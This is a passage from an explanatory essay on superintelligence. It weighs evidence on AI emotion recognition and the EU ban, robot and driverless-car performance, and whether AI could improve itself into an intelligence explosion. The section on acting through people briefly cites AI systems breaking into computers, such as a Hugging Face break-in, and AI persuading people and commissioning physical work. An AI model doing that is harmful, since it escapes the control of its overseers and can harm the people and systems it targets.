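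Much less is known about specificity, because most studies do not report how often a facial expression appears without the emotion. Some evidence comes from smiles in two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced the smile that supposedly shows real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

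Researchers on Ekman's side dispute the interpretation more than the numbers. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, reanalysed the 2021 results and found an association between emotions and the predicted facial signals up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also argue that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out relevant studies, such as those on amusement, and that including these would have strengthened the association.

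Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in social psychology, where most effects are small, and it is good evidence that emotions influence faces. But at that level one quantity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is far too little for judging an individual. Witkower and colleagues make a strong case that faces reveal something about emotion, but they have not shown that a stranger's scowl is a reliable sign of anger, and most commercial uses need that reliability.

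Ekman's successors have also moved beyond six emotions. Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist who has defended the Darwinian tradition against Barrett, and his colleagues propose 20 or more expressions that involve more than the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* compared 45,231 videos of facial reactions from North America, Europe and Japan with what the people in them reported feeling, and found at least 12 dimensions of expression that distinguished their experiences. Faces seem to contain more information than six categories can capture, though a pattern across tens of thousands of videos may still reveal little about one person on one occasion.

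### How much a scowl reveals

Even a reliable sign of an emotion can be a poor guide if the emotion is rare. Suppose that 5% of people are angry at a given moment, that 30% of angry people scowl, and that 10% of everyone else scowls too, perhaps because they are concentrating or facing the sun. Only the 30% figure has much evidence behind it. Of 1,000 people, 50 are angry and 15 of them scowl. Of the other 950, 95 scowl. So about 14% of the people scowling (15 of 110) are angry.

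A camera that detected every scowl perfectly would do no better, because the uncertainty is in the link between scowls and anger. The other two rates matter a great deal:

| Angry people who scowl | Others who scowl | People who are angry | Chance that a scowling person is angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 61% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 75% |

The last row could describe two people arguing. Someone who knows about the argument can read a scowl much better than someone who sees only the face, and the same would be true of a machine.

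Combining signs also helps. In the first row, a scowl triples the odds of anger, from 1:19 to 3:19. Three independent signs, each as informative as a scowl, would raise the odds to 27:19, or a 59% chance. But real signs are seldom independent. A person who is concentrating may scowl, stop talking and answer curtly without being angry.

A machine could most plausibly surpass people at inferring feelings by combining many weak signs with knowledge of the situation and a long record of how one person behaves. Barrett and colleagues allow for this possibility. They write that bodily responses to the same emotion vary for reasons that may depend on context, or that current instruments may be too crude to detect, and they call such variation "unexplained rather than random". But the machine's advantage would come mostly from access to people's lives, so a much cleverer system with a single photograph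 would not have it.

### Recent models and benchmarks

Newer systems are built on language models that also take in images, video and sound. They can describe a person's apparent emotion in a sentence and give reasons, rather than only choosing from a list. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) presents one such system and a benchmark. According to the paper, general models of this kind do very well on other tasks with images and text but remain limited at emotional reasoning. The paper attributes some of the weaknesses of the system's first version to a small, low-quality training set. The benchmark is meant to provide a standard evaluation, because scores from different papers are hard to compare without one.

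Researchers have also begun to test harder cases. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which emotional cues conflict and others that allow any emotion word as an answer. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) addresses conflicting cues in speech, as when someone says "great" in a flat voice. Conflicting cues are a better test than posed clips, in which face, voice and words usually agree.

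Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, write that machines now recognize emotion from video, audio and text as accurately as people do, even in natural recordings, citing a 2018 article. If annotators labeled the recordings, this means that machines agree with the annotators about as often as another person would. It does not show that either the machine or the person knows what the speaker felt.

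Benchmarks can also make the task look easier than it is in use. Many contain roughly equal numbers of clips for each emotion, whereas strong emotions are rare in most offices and shops. In the scowl example, if 5% of people are angry instead of half, the share of scowling people who are angry falls from 75% to 14%, with no change in the software.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel and colleagues' own experiment tested reasoning about emotions in words. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five established multiple-choice tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies.

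| Test | What it asks | Basis of the correct answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Which emotion a situation most likely causes | A theory of how people appraise events | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions a described person feels | Typical cues for each emotion, from theory and research | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What would help most in a distressing situation | Experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
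| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Which thoughts help with one's own emotions at work | A list of helpful and unhelpful strategies | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to respond to a colleague's or client's emotion | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

All six models scored more than one standard deviation above the human average, and ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two above. If human scores follow a normal distribution, those two did better than about 98% of people. Newer models have since replaced all six.

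The models' lead is probably not mainly due to the questions appearing in their training data. The training data might have included the first three tests, which are available online in full. But the lead was larger on the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, at 30 points in both parts, and the regulation questions cannot be reprinted because of copyright.

The human standard was fairly low. Most of the original participants were students or paid online workers, not therapists or mediators. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, the average score was 62%.

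A more serious limit is how the tests decide which answer is correct. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. The options include staying to listen at the risk of being late and cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him. The correct answer comes from a theory of conflict management, and sensible people could disagree with it. A model trained on a great deal of psychology has an advantage on such questions, and a high score shows that it can identify what psychologists recommend. That is useful for giving advice, but the researchers caution that real conversations are more ambiguous than test questions and that the tests reflect Western ideas about emotion.

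None of the five tests involves a face or a voice. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test has a part on recognising emotion from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and colleagues used only the regulation and management parts. Their result is strong evidence that language models reason well about emotions already put into words, but almost no evidence about whether they can notice an emotion nobody has mentioned.

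### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act reflects the scientific doubts about emotion recognition. It defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images or voice recordings. Article 5 prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

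The EU AI Act gives its reasons in recitals, introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it. *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems* expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues used the same criteria. The recital adds that employers and schools have much more power than the people they would be monitoring.

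Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job interviews and school admissions. Safety exceptions cover threats to life and health but not fraud, and a system that looks for burnout does not qualify for the medical exception. Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?*, a Polish business article, lists the Commission's examples of forbidden uses, including analysing call-centre workers' voices and using cameras to track shop staff's satisfaction. Detecting a drowsy driver is allowed, since the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

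An employer may still analyse customers' faces, as long as the system does not track staff. The ban covers the technology with the weakest evidence behind it, but not inferring emotions from written text, a task at which language models have outscored people. An employer could have a model assess the mood of employees' messages without breaking this article, though data-protection law would still apply.

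Enforcement has been slow, and no fine under the emotion ban has been widely reported. *Emotionserkennung verboten*, a German trade article, reports that start-ups still sell banned tools and predicts that national regulators will soon take up their first cases. The clearest precedent is a 2022 decision, made before the Act, in which Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data-protection law by using AI to assess customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

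Changes to the Act in 2026 left the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education in force. Elsewhere, emotion recognition counts as "high-risk" and will be subject to requirements such as documentation and human oversight, but lawmakers postponed these to 2 December 2027, according to Forsal.pl's *AI odrzuciło twoje CV?*. A new ban on AI-generated sexual images made without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

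Police use is one of the high-risk cases. The European Parliament had proposed to ban it unconditionally, and the legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar argues in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque* that the ban should have been adopted. His main concern is a machine that could detect feelings that other people can't see or that a person is not yet aware of, and he proposes a right to "opacity" against the state. Better systems would weaken the Act's scientific objection but make Bouchagiar's more urgent.

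### What superhuman could mean here

Most emotion benchmarks use human opinion as the reference, and a machine can't be much better than its reference. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a face angry and 40 call it sad. A typical annotator matches the majority 60% of the time, while a program that always predicts the majority's choice matches it every time. The program's score would be superhuman, but only at predicting annotators' labels. If the person was in fact sad, the program was wrong and the 40 annotators who said so were right.

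A person's own report of how they feel is a better reference for judging the machine's accuracy. Researchers could record volunteers during ordinary days, ask them at random moments how they feel, and have the machine, strangers and close friends each estimate the answer. Beating the strangers would be a modest result for the machine, and beating the friends would mean more because they know the person's habits and circumstances.

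Such a test should have each judge give a probability and score the squared error, as Chojecki does for forecasts. Counting correct answers would be misleading, because if 5% of people are angry, a system that always predicts "not angry" is right 95% of the time. With the illustrative rates above, someone who always says 5% has an average squared error of 0.0475. A judge who spots every scowl and adjusts the probability correctly each time reduces that to about 0.0466, an improvement of 2%. A system would need a much larger improvement to justify the claim that it can read anger.

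Self-reports are also limited, because people may be unaware of a feeling or unwilling to admit it, and some have alexithymia, a difficulty in putting feelings into words. If volunteers gave different answers when they watched the same clip of themselves twice, that would limit how well any system could score.

No known physiological measurement identifies an emotion. The skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and it also rises in other emotional states. Patterns of brain activity that seem to distinguish emotions in one study have not been replicated in later studies. The search for a bodily signature of anger is also circular, because researchers must first know when someone is angry, and they usually find out by asking. For now, pulse and skin readings are better used as extra information for the system than as a standard for judging it.

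Tests of emotion reading could use later behaviour as the reference, since it doesn't depend on anyone's description. For example, a system could be asked to predict which callers will hang up in the next minute or which employees will resign within three months. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, make a related criticism of research on people. Theories of emotion hold that expressions exist to guide how others respond, but experiments almost always ask participants to name the emotion and rarely measure what they do next. The equivalent test for a machine would be whether it calms upset customers more often than a trained employee does. A system might succeed without reading feelings, since AI has already out-persuaded experts using only text.

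Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to feeling. A contented employee may resign for better pay, and a system could predict the resignation from salary data without reading any emotion. Testers could measure how much the face and voice contribute by comparing the scores of two systems, one given all the information and the other given everything except the recordings of face and voice. If the first system also predicted people's behaviour better than their own reports of how they felt did, that would be the best available evidence that a machine can detect feelings people cannot report.

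## Whether machine intelligence carries over to the physical world

All three explainers that list what a superintelligence could do mention bomb disposal, which requires physical ability as well as intelligence. Some people expect a good enough mind to find ways to act in the physical world. It could learn to control existing machines, design better ones, or get people to do the work by using two of the abilities on Bostrom's list, earning money and persuasion. Others think that bodies, data and time impose limits separate from intelligence. Kelly, for example, argued that thinking can't replace experiments.

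Most definitions avoid the dispute by leaving out physical tasks. Morris and colleagues leave them out of their grid, though they allow that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. Hendrycks and colleagues omit movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Genewein and colleagues write that an AI's interfaces with the world "will also matter greatly", but they make no forecasts about robotics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes in its collection an older test that does require a body, so a system could satisfy most definitions of superintelligence and still fail it. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should have to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee.

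A system can act on the physical world directly, by controlling a robot or vehicle, or indirectly, by getting people, online services, factories or automated laboratories to do things for it. A system that controlled robots badly could still do a great deal indirectly, so poor results from robots don't settle how much a superintelligence could do.

### From a camera image to a movement

Most general-purpose robots now run a vision-language-action model. According to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), such a model takes in camera images, a written instruction and the state of the robot's own body, and puts out a short sequence of actions. For the instruction "put the mug on the shelf", the steps are roughly these:

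1. The cameras take pictures from several angles, and a neural network converts each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers.
2. The software converts the words of the instruction into lists of numbers too, and adds the current angles of the robot's joints and the position of its hand.
3. A large network, often one that developers first trained on ordinary images and text, combines all these numbers. Its earlier training is what connects the word "mug" with the patches that show a mug.
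4. The network puts out the next movements, perhaps 50 small changes in the position of the arm and the grip of the hand.
5. The motors carry out some or all of these movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the mug is on the shelf.

Some robot models choose each movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses a word. The robot maker Figure argues in *Helix*, a description of its own model, that this becomes unwieldy for a body with many joints, so its model outputs continuous values instead. A large network is also too slow to steer fingers. Figure therefore uses one network to interpret the scene and the instruction, and a faster one to send 200 commands a second to 35 upper-body joints, according to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*.

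The repetition in step 5 lets a robot correct its mistakes, but it can also make them worse. If the hand nudges the mug, the next picture differs slightly from any in the training data, and the next movement is more likely to be wrong. After several such errors, the robot may be in a situation its training did not cover at all.

### Why robots have less to learn from

Developers of language models could start with the text that people had already put on the internet. No similar archive existed of movements with the matching motor commands, so robot developers have to make one. They usually do this by teleoperation, in which a person moves a control arm, the robot copies it, and software records everything. For the real-world part of *RoboDojo* (2026), a robot benchmark, four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, about 18 hours in total. The phone and car company Xiaomi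 reports in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) that it trained a model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movements.

The variety of the training data matters as well as the quantity. *GAE* (2025) attributes many failures to a lack of variety, because a model trained on too few kinds of example tends to memorise particular movements. If the cup stood on the left in every demonstration, the arm may go left wherever the cup is.

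Figure is trying to get round the shortage with videos that people film of their everyday activities, using a phone app or a wearable camera. The company claims that more than 86,000 people contribute each week and that the collection grows by 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. At that rate it would gain 100,000 hours in two days. That is about four hours a week from each contributor, which is plausible. But a video doesn't record how hard a hand presses, and a robot's hand differs from a person's, so an hour of video is probably much less useful than an hour of robot data.

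Simulation offers almost unlimited practice, and some skills learned there carry over to physical robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. Figure varied the simulated conditions widely so that the real world would look like one more variation, then put the controller directly on its robots.

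Handling objects is harder to simulate than moving a body. A simulated plug slides into its socket with whatever friction the programmer chose, while a real plug can catch on an edge that is a fraction of a millimetre out. *RoboDojo* lists contact between objects, noisy cameras, inaccurate motors and delays among the things simulations capture badly. *RoboArena* (2025), a project where several laboratories compare models on real robots, notes that even simulations built for realism sometimes mispredict how well a model will do.

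### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

RoboDojo provides the most useful independent evidence, since no company takes part in its official evaluation. Its staff tested ten models on the 18 real tasks, with each model attempting each task ten times. Three people scored every attempt without knowing which model had made it. The best model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 23 of its 180 attempts (12.8%). It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never plugged in a charger. The worst model completed none of its attempts. Experienced people teleoperating the same arms succeeded every time.

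The operators' perfect score shows that the arms were good enough for these tasks and that the models controlled them badly. This supports the view that intelligence is the missing part. But the benchmark's makers had chosen tasks that their operators could demonstrate, so the score doesn't show that today's arms are good enough for everything. They also trained the models themselves, and a developer might get better results from its own model.

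Physical Intelligence has reported better results for π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, but concedes that the model does not always succeed on the first try and that the company was not aiming for high dexterity. These results are compatible with RoboDojo's, since several RoboDojo tasks require precise manipulation.

The best of 30 models succeeded 8.8% of the time on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, compared with 76% for human operators. The model that led in ordinary scenes scored 22 out of 100 for partial progress in those scenes, and under 2 when the testers changed the lighting, background and clutter. Xiaomi reports that its newer model beat the runner-up on RoboDojo's simulated tasks by about five percentage points. If the runner-up was the model with the 8.8% success rate, Xiaomi's succeeds about 14% of the time.

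Changes also lower performance in other tests, but by very different amounts. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used four real household tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) is a cheap real-world benchmark that other laboratories can copy, and *X2Real* (2026) is a simulated one. In the table, ACT is a smaller model that doesn't contain a language model, and wall-oss-preview is an internal model from the same developer as X2Real, the benchmark it was tested on.

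| Test | Model | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* | π0 | 72% | about 58% |
| *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* | ACT | 48% | 5% |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | ACT | 18% | 8% |
| *X2Real* | wall-oss-preview | 54% | 34% |

ACT's score under familiar conditions differs by 30 points between the two real-world tests, so the tasks and the set-up matter as much as the model. Comparisons within each row are more reliable, and they suggest that models with broad training keep much more of their skill when conditions change, as one would expect if what models lack is varied data.

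New tasks are a harder test than new objects. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged 24% success on tasks outside its training. Even on familiar tasks, its success rate ranged from 100% at taking meat off a grill to 0% at placing cups.

The most impressive recent result comes from a company and has not been independently confirmed. In September 2026 Figure tested a model called Helix 2.5 in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. The humanoid robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed, and it succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that partial results counted as failures, as did any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety. Figure had already trained the model on all three tasks, but in other places and with other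 objects. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures have not been peer-reviewed.

Figure also trained an otherwise identical model without the videos of people, and it succeeded only 8–9% of the time. The earlier Helix 02 started from a model that already handled language and images, while Helix 2.5 was trained from scratch, first on the videos. The gain therefore came from more experience of movement, not from a better grasp of language. Figure did not test what a stronger language model would have added, so general intelligence might help too.

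### Why 98% is not enough

A household chore or factory job takes many steps, and a robot that can't recover from a mistake has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

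Raising a success rate from 98% to 99.9% means failing one-twentieth as often. Figure's result can be read the same way. To tidy away 14 toys with an overall success rate of 56%, a robot would have to succeed with each toy about 96% of the time. The model may therefore be better at single movements than its overall score suggests, and still be far from useful in a home.

Robots complete long tasks much more often if they can recover from mistakes. Suppose a robot with 98% success at each step detects nine out of ten of its failures and tries once more, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.8% of the time, and a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time. A person folding laundry constantly makes small mistakes and corrects them without much thought, but current robot models are weak at this. X2Real gives one model a progress score of 34 out of 100 but a success rate under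 5%, because the model often began a task correctly and seldom finished it. Some mistakes, such as dropping a glass or cutting the wrong wire on a bomb, allow no second attempt.

### Humanoid robots in paid work

Factories reduce these difficulties by limiting the task and controlling the surroundings. During a ten-month pilot in 2025, a Figure robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW counted more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

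City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese wheel-bearing factory where humanoid robots load parts with a success rate above 98%. At first they couldn't hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps, because oil on the floor, passing workers and changing light made conditions different from those in the laboratory. They take 35 to 40 seconds for each part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At exactly 98%, a robot working at that speed would fail about once every half hour, and someone would have to deal with it. After a year, the robots had run for about 1,000 hours. If that is the total for the whole group, it is roughly half of what one full-time worker does in a year.

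Orders for humanoid robots are growing quickly from a low base. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of them over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments quadrupled in a year but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. By comparison, factories worldwide already use about five million ordinary industrial robots, most of which repeat programmed movements and need very little intelligence.

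Home robots are further behind. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise it through unfamiliar chores.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the most mature case of AI that acts directly in public. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its own count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries. California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

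In November 2026 the state nevertheless barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the service there an "imminent hazard". Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua (2026) writes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that nobody was hurt, but that corrections made after similar incidents in May had evidently not worked. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, but its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

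Both sets of facts can be true because a car can be much safer than people on average and still handle a rare situation badly, and a fleet that drives this much will often encounter rare situations. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says Waymo keeps changing its software, so its past safety record is an imperfect guide to how safe the current version is. He also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff help them when they have problems.

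Driving is also easier than housework in one important way, because a car is supposed to avoid touching things and so hardly needs to predict what happens when objects meet. Seventeen years of work have produced cars that drive very well but still have trouble with roadworks. People who expect robots in homes within a year or two need to explain why learning to handle objects should go faster. The best reason is probably that today's developers are starting with much stronger models and far more data than Google had in 2009.

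### Acting through people and laboratories

A system can avoid most of these difficulties by getting people to do the physical work. Anyone can order parts, book a courier or commission a prototype by email, and the supplier doesn't need to know whether the customer is a person. The experiments on persuasion and the break-in at Hugging Face suggest that AI systems are better at persuading people and breaking into computers than at plugging in a charger. But the system still depends on people being able to carry out its instructions.

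*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience were assigned a set of biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them, a difference well within chance.

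That is four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The models dated from mid-2025, and no similar trial with 2026 models has appeared. Still, the same models did very well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to treat scores on those tests as a measure of what happens in the lab. The trial is weaker evidence about a system that works through experienced technicians, who have the manual skills that beginners lack.

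Automated laboratories run experiments without human hands. In the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays, while software chooses the recipes and revises them after failures. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made well over half of nearly 60 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that many of the supposed discoveries were slightly disordered versions of known compounds.

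The robots seem to have worked, and the dispute was about how the software interpreted the results. A more intelligent system should interpret results better, but it could still run only the experiments its equipment allows. A laboratory built for mixing powders can't grow cells, and somebody has to build and supply a new one.

### Limits that intelligence could and could not remove

Control is the limit that more intelligence seems most likely to remove, since people operating the same robot arms already do far better than the models. More intelligence could plausibly improve planning and design too. A superintelligence might learn from fewer demonstrations, choose more informative experiments, or design a hand that is easier to control. Any new skill could also spread quickly, because developers can copy software to every robot of the same type in a day. A great improvement in control might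 therefore first take effect through robots already in use.

The number of machines can't grow that fast. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Entrepreneur en Español's *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo*. That forecast already assumes output nearly doubles every year. According to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026), the British company Humanoid plans to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032, and has agreed on a five-year supply of at least a million actuators, the parts that move the joints. If each robot needs 30, a million is enough for about 33,000. A superintelligence could improve the design and the production line, but someone would still have to build the line, and its suppliers would have to expand too.

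Machines also wear out. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, reports that the BMW pilot exposed reliability problems in the robot's forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure redesigned for its next robot. Better simulation would reveal some weaknesses in advance, but others appear only after thousands of hours of use, which a company can accumulate sooner by running many robots at once.

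Driverless cars show how long it can take to gather evidence about rare events. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At the average rate for human drivers, that distance would involve about one death every five months, so Waymo would need several years to show from deaths alone that one version of its software was safer than people. A more intelligent designer might produce a better version in an afternoon, but could only get that proof sooner by putting more cars on the road. Regulators could accept other evidence, such as minor crashes and simulations, but that decision would be up to people, however intelligent the designer.

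### Evidence that would settle the question

The performance gap between models and human operators on the same robot is the most useful measure to follow. Testers could put one robot in homes chosen by someone other than its maker, and have a model and a remote operator attempt the same chores. If the gap closed as general models improved, without much new robot data, that would strongly support the view that intelligence carries over to the physical world. If it closed only as fast as companies collected new movement data, critics of that view would be right that data are a separate limit.

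A test of indirect action could give an AI system a budget, an email account and a physical goal, such as producing a working water pump to a new specification. Experienced engineers would get the same goal and budget. The testers would record how long each side spent making decisions and how long it spent waiting for parts, deliveries and test results. If the engineers spent most of their time waiting, even an AI that made perfect decisions instantly could save only the remaining time, unless it also found a way to shorten the waits.

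## Whether AI systems can improve themselves without people

Self-improvement is on nearly every list of what a superintelligence could do, and the American bills treat a system's ability to modify itself as a danger. Unlike the other capabilities, it would also explain how a superintelligence could come to exist. If AI can improve AI, people only have to build a system good enough to take over the research, and that system and its successors could then develop a superintelligence.

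The argument comes from Good, who reasoned that a machine better than every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, that its successors could design better ones still, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. The last step is weak because the improvements could shrink with each generation. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and each later improvement is half the one before, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

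Good's conclusion also requires a premise that Chalmers supplied in 2010, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are good, but they don't show that the premise is false of AI research today. Economists have since turned the premise into a number they can try to estimate.

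### What counts as self-improvement

Everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" for some feedback from a model's abilities to better models, as METR (2026) notes, but some people mean any such feedback, while others mean only feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, or a process with no people in it. Much of the disagreement about whether it has started comes from mixing up three situations:

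- **A system changes itself while it runs.** It might save notes for later, rewrite its own software or update its parameters. Most current models have fixed parameters once training ends, so a chatbot learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless other software stores it.
- **AI tools speed up human researchers.** They write code, search the literature and run experiments, while people choose the questions and judge the results.
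- **AI does the whole research cycle.** It chooses the questions, runs the experiments, judges the results and trains the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors.

Good's argument doesn't require a system to modify itself, since it also covers a model with fixed parameters that designs its own replacement. A system that does modify itself, but only by improving its own notes, might never get much better.

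Genewein and colleagues point out that, besides designing better systems, AI models can produce data that improve their successors, and groups of models can divide up work and use the resources they save to grow. AlphaZero improved through data it produced itself. It searched for good moves, trained its network on the results and used the better network to search again, without any change to its design. That cycle worked without people because the rules of the game determined who had won, but most AI research has no comparable way to judge results automatically.

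### A simple model

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research AI systems can do on a fixed set of chips in a given time. Let R be all the research done so far. The model has two equations:

A = R^r

dR/dt = A

The first equation relates the quality of the software to the total research done so far. The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the quality of the software, and if r is lower, the quality less than doubles. In the second equation, AI does all the research, so research accumulates faster as the software improves.

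Each doubling of R requires twice as much new research as the one before, but the AI works 2^r times as fast. The doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go like this:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
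| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times | 1.3 days | 2.2 years |

In the model, progress slows down when r is below 1, even if AI does all the research, and speeds up without limit when r is above 1. At r = 1.2, the equations fit infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, which is physically impossible. The model is useful for seeing whether progress would accelerate at first, but it can't predict where the acceleration would end.

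Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio, who signed the call for a ban on superintelligence.

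*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which found that returns to software research may be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive. One discussion of how to use that study gives a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42 for r, the measure of these returns, which is consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion.

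### What the model leaves out

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. By one estimate that economists cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the answer depends on whether thought can replace experiments. If it can, an explosion looks possible. If it can't, the available chips limit research effort, and an explosion would require returns to research so high that a human team of constant size could already have caused one. Their attempt to measure how well thought replaces experiments was inconclusive.

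According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments are sometimes a good guide to large models, but algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale, which suggests that some improvements only work with more compute.

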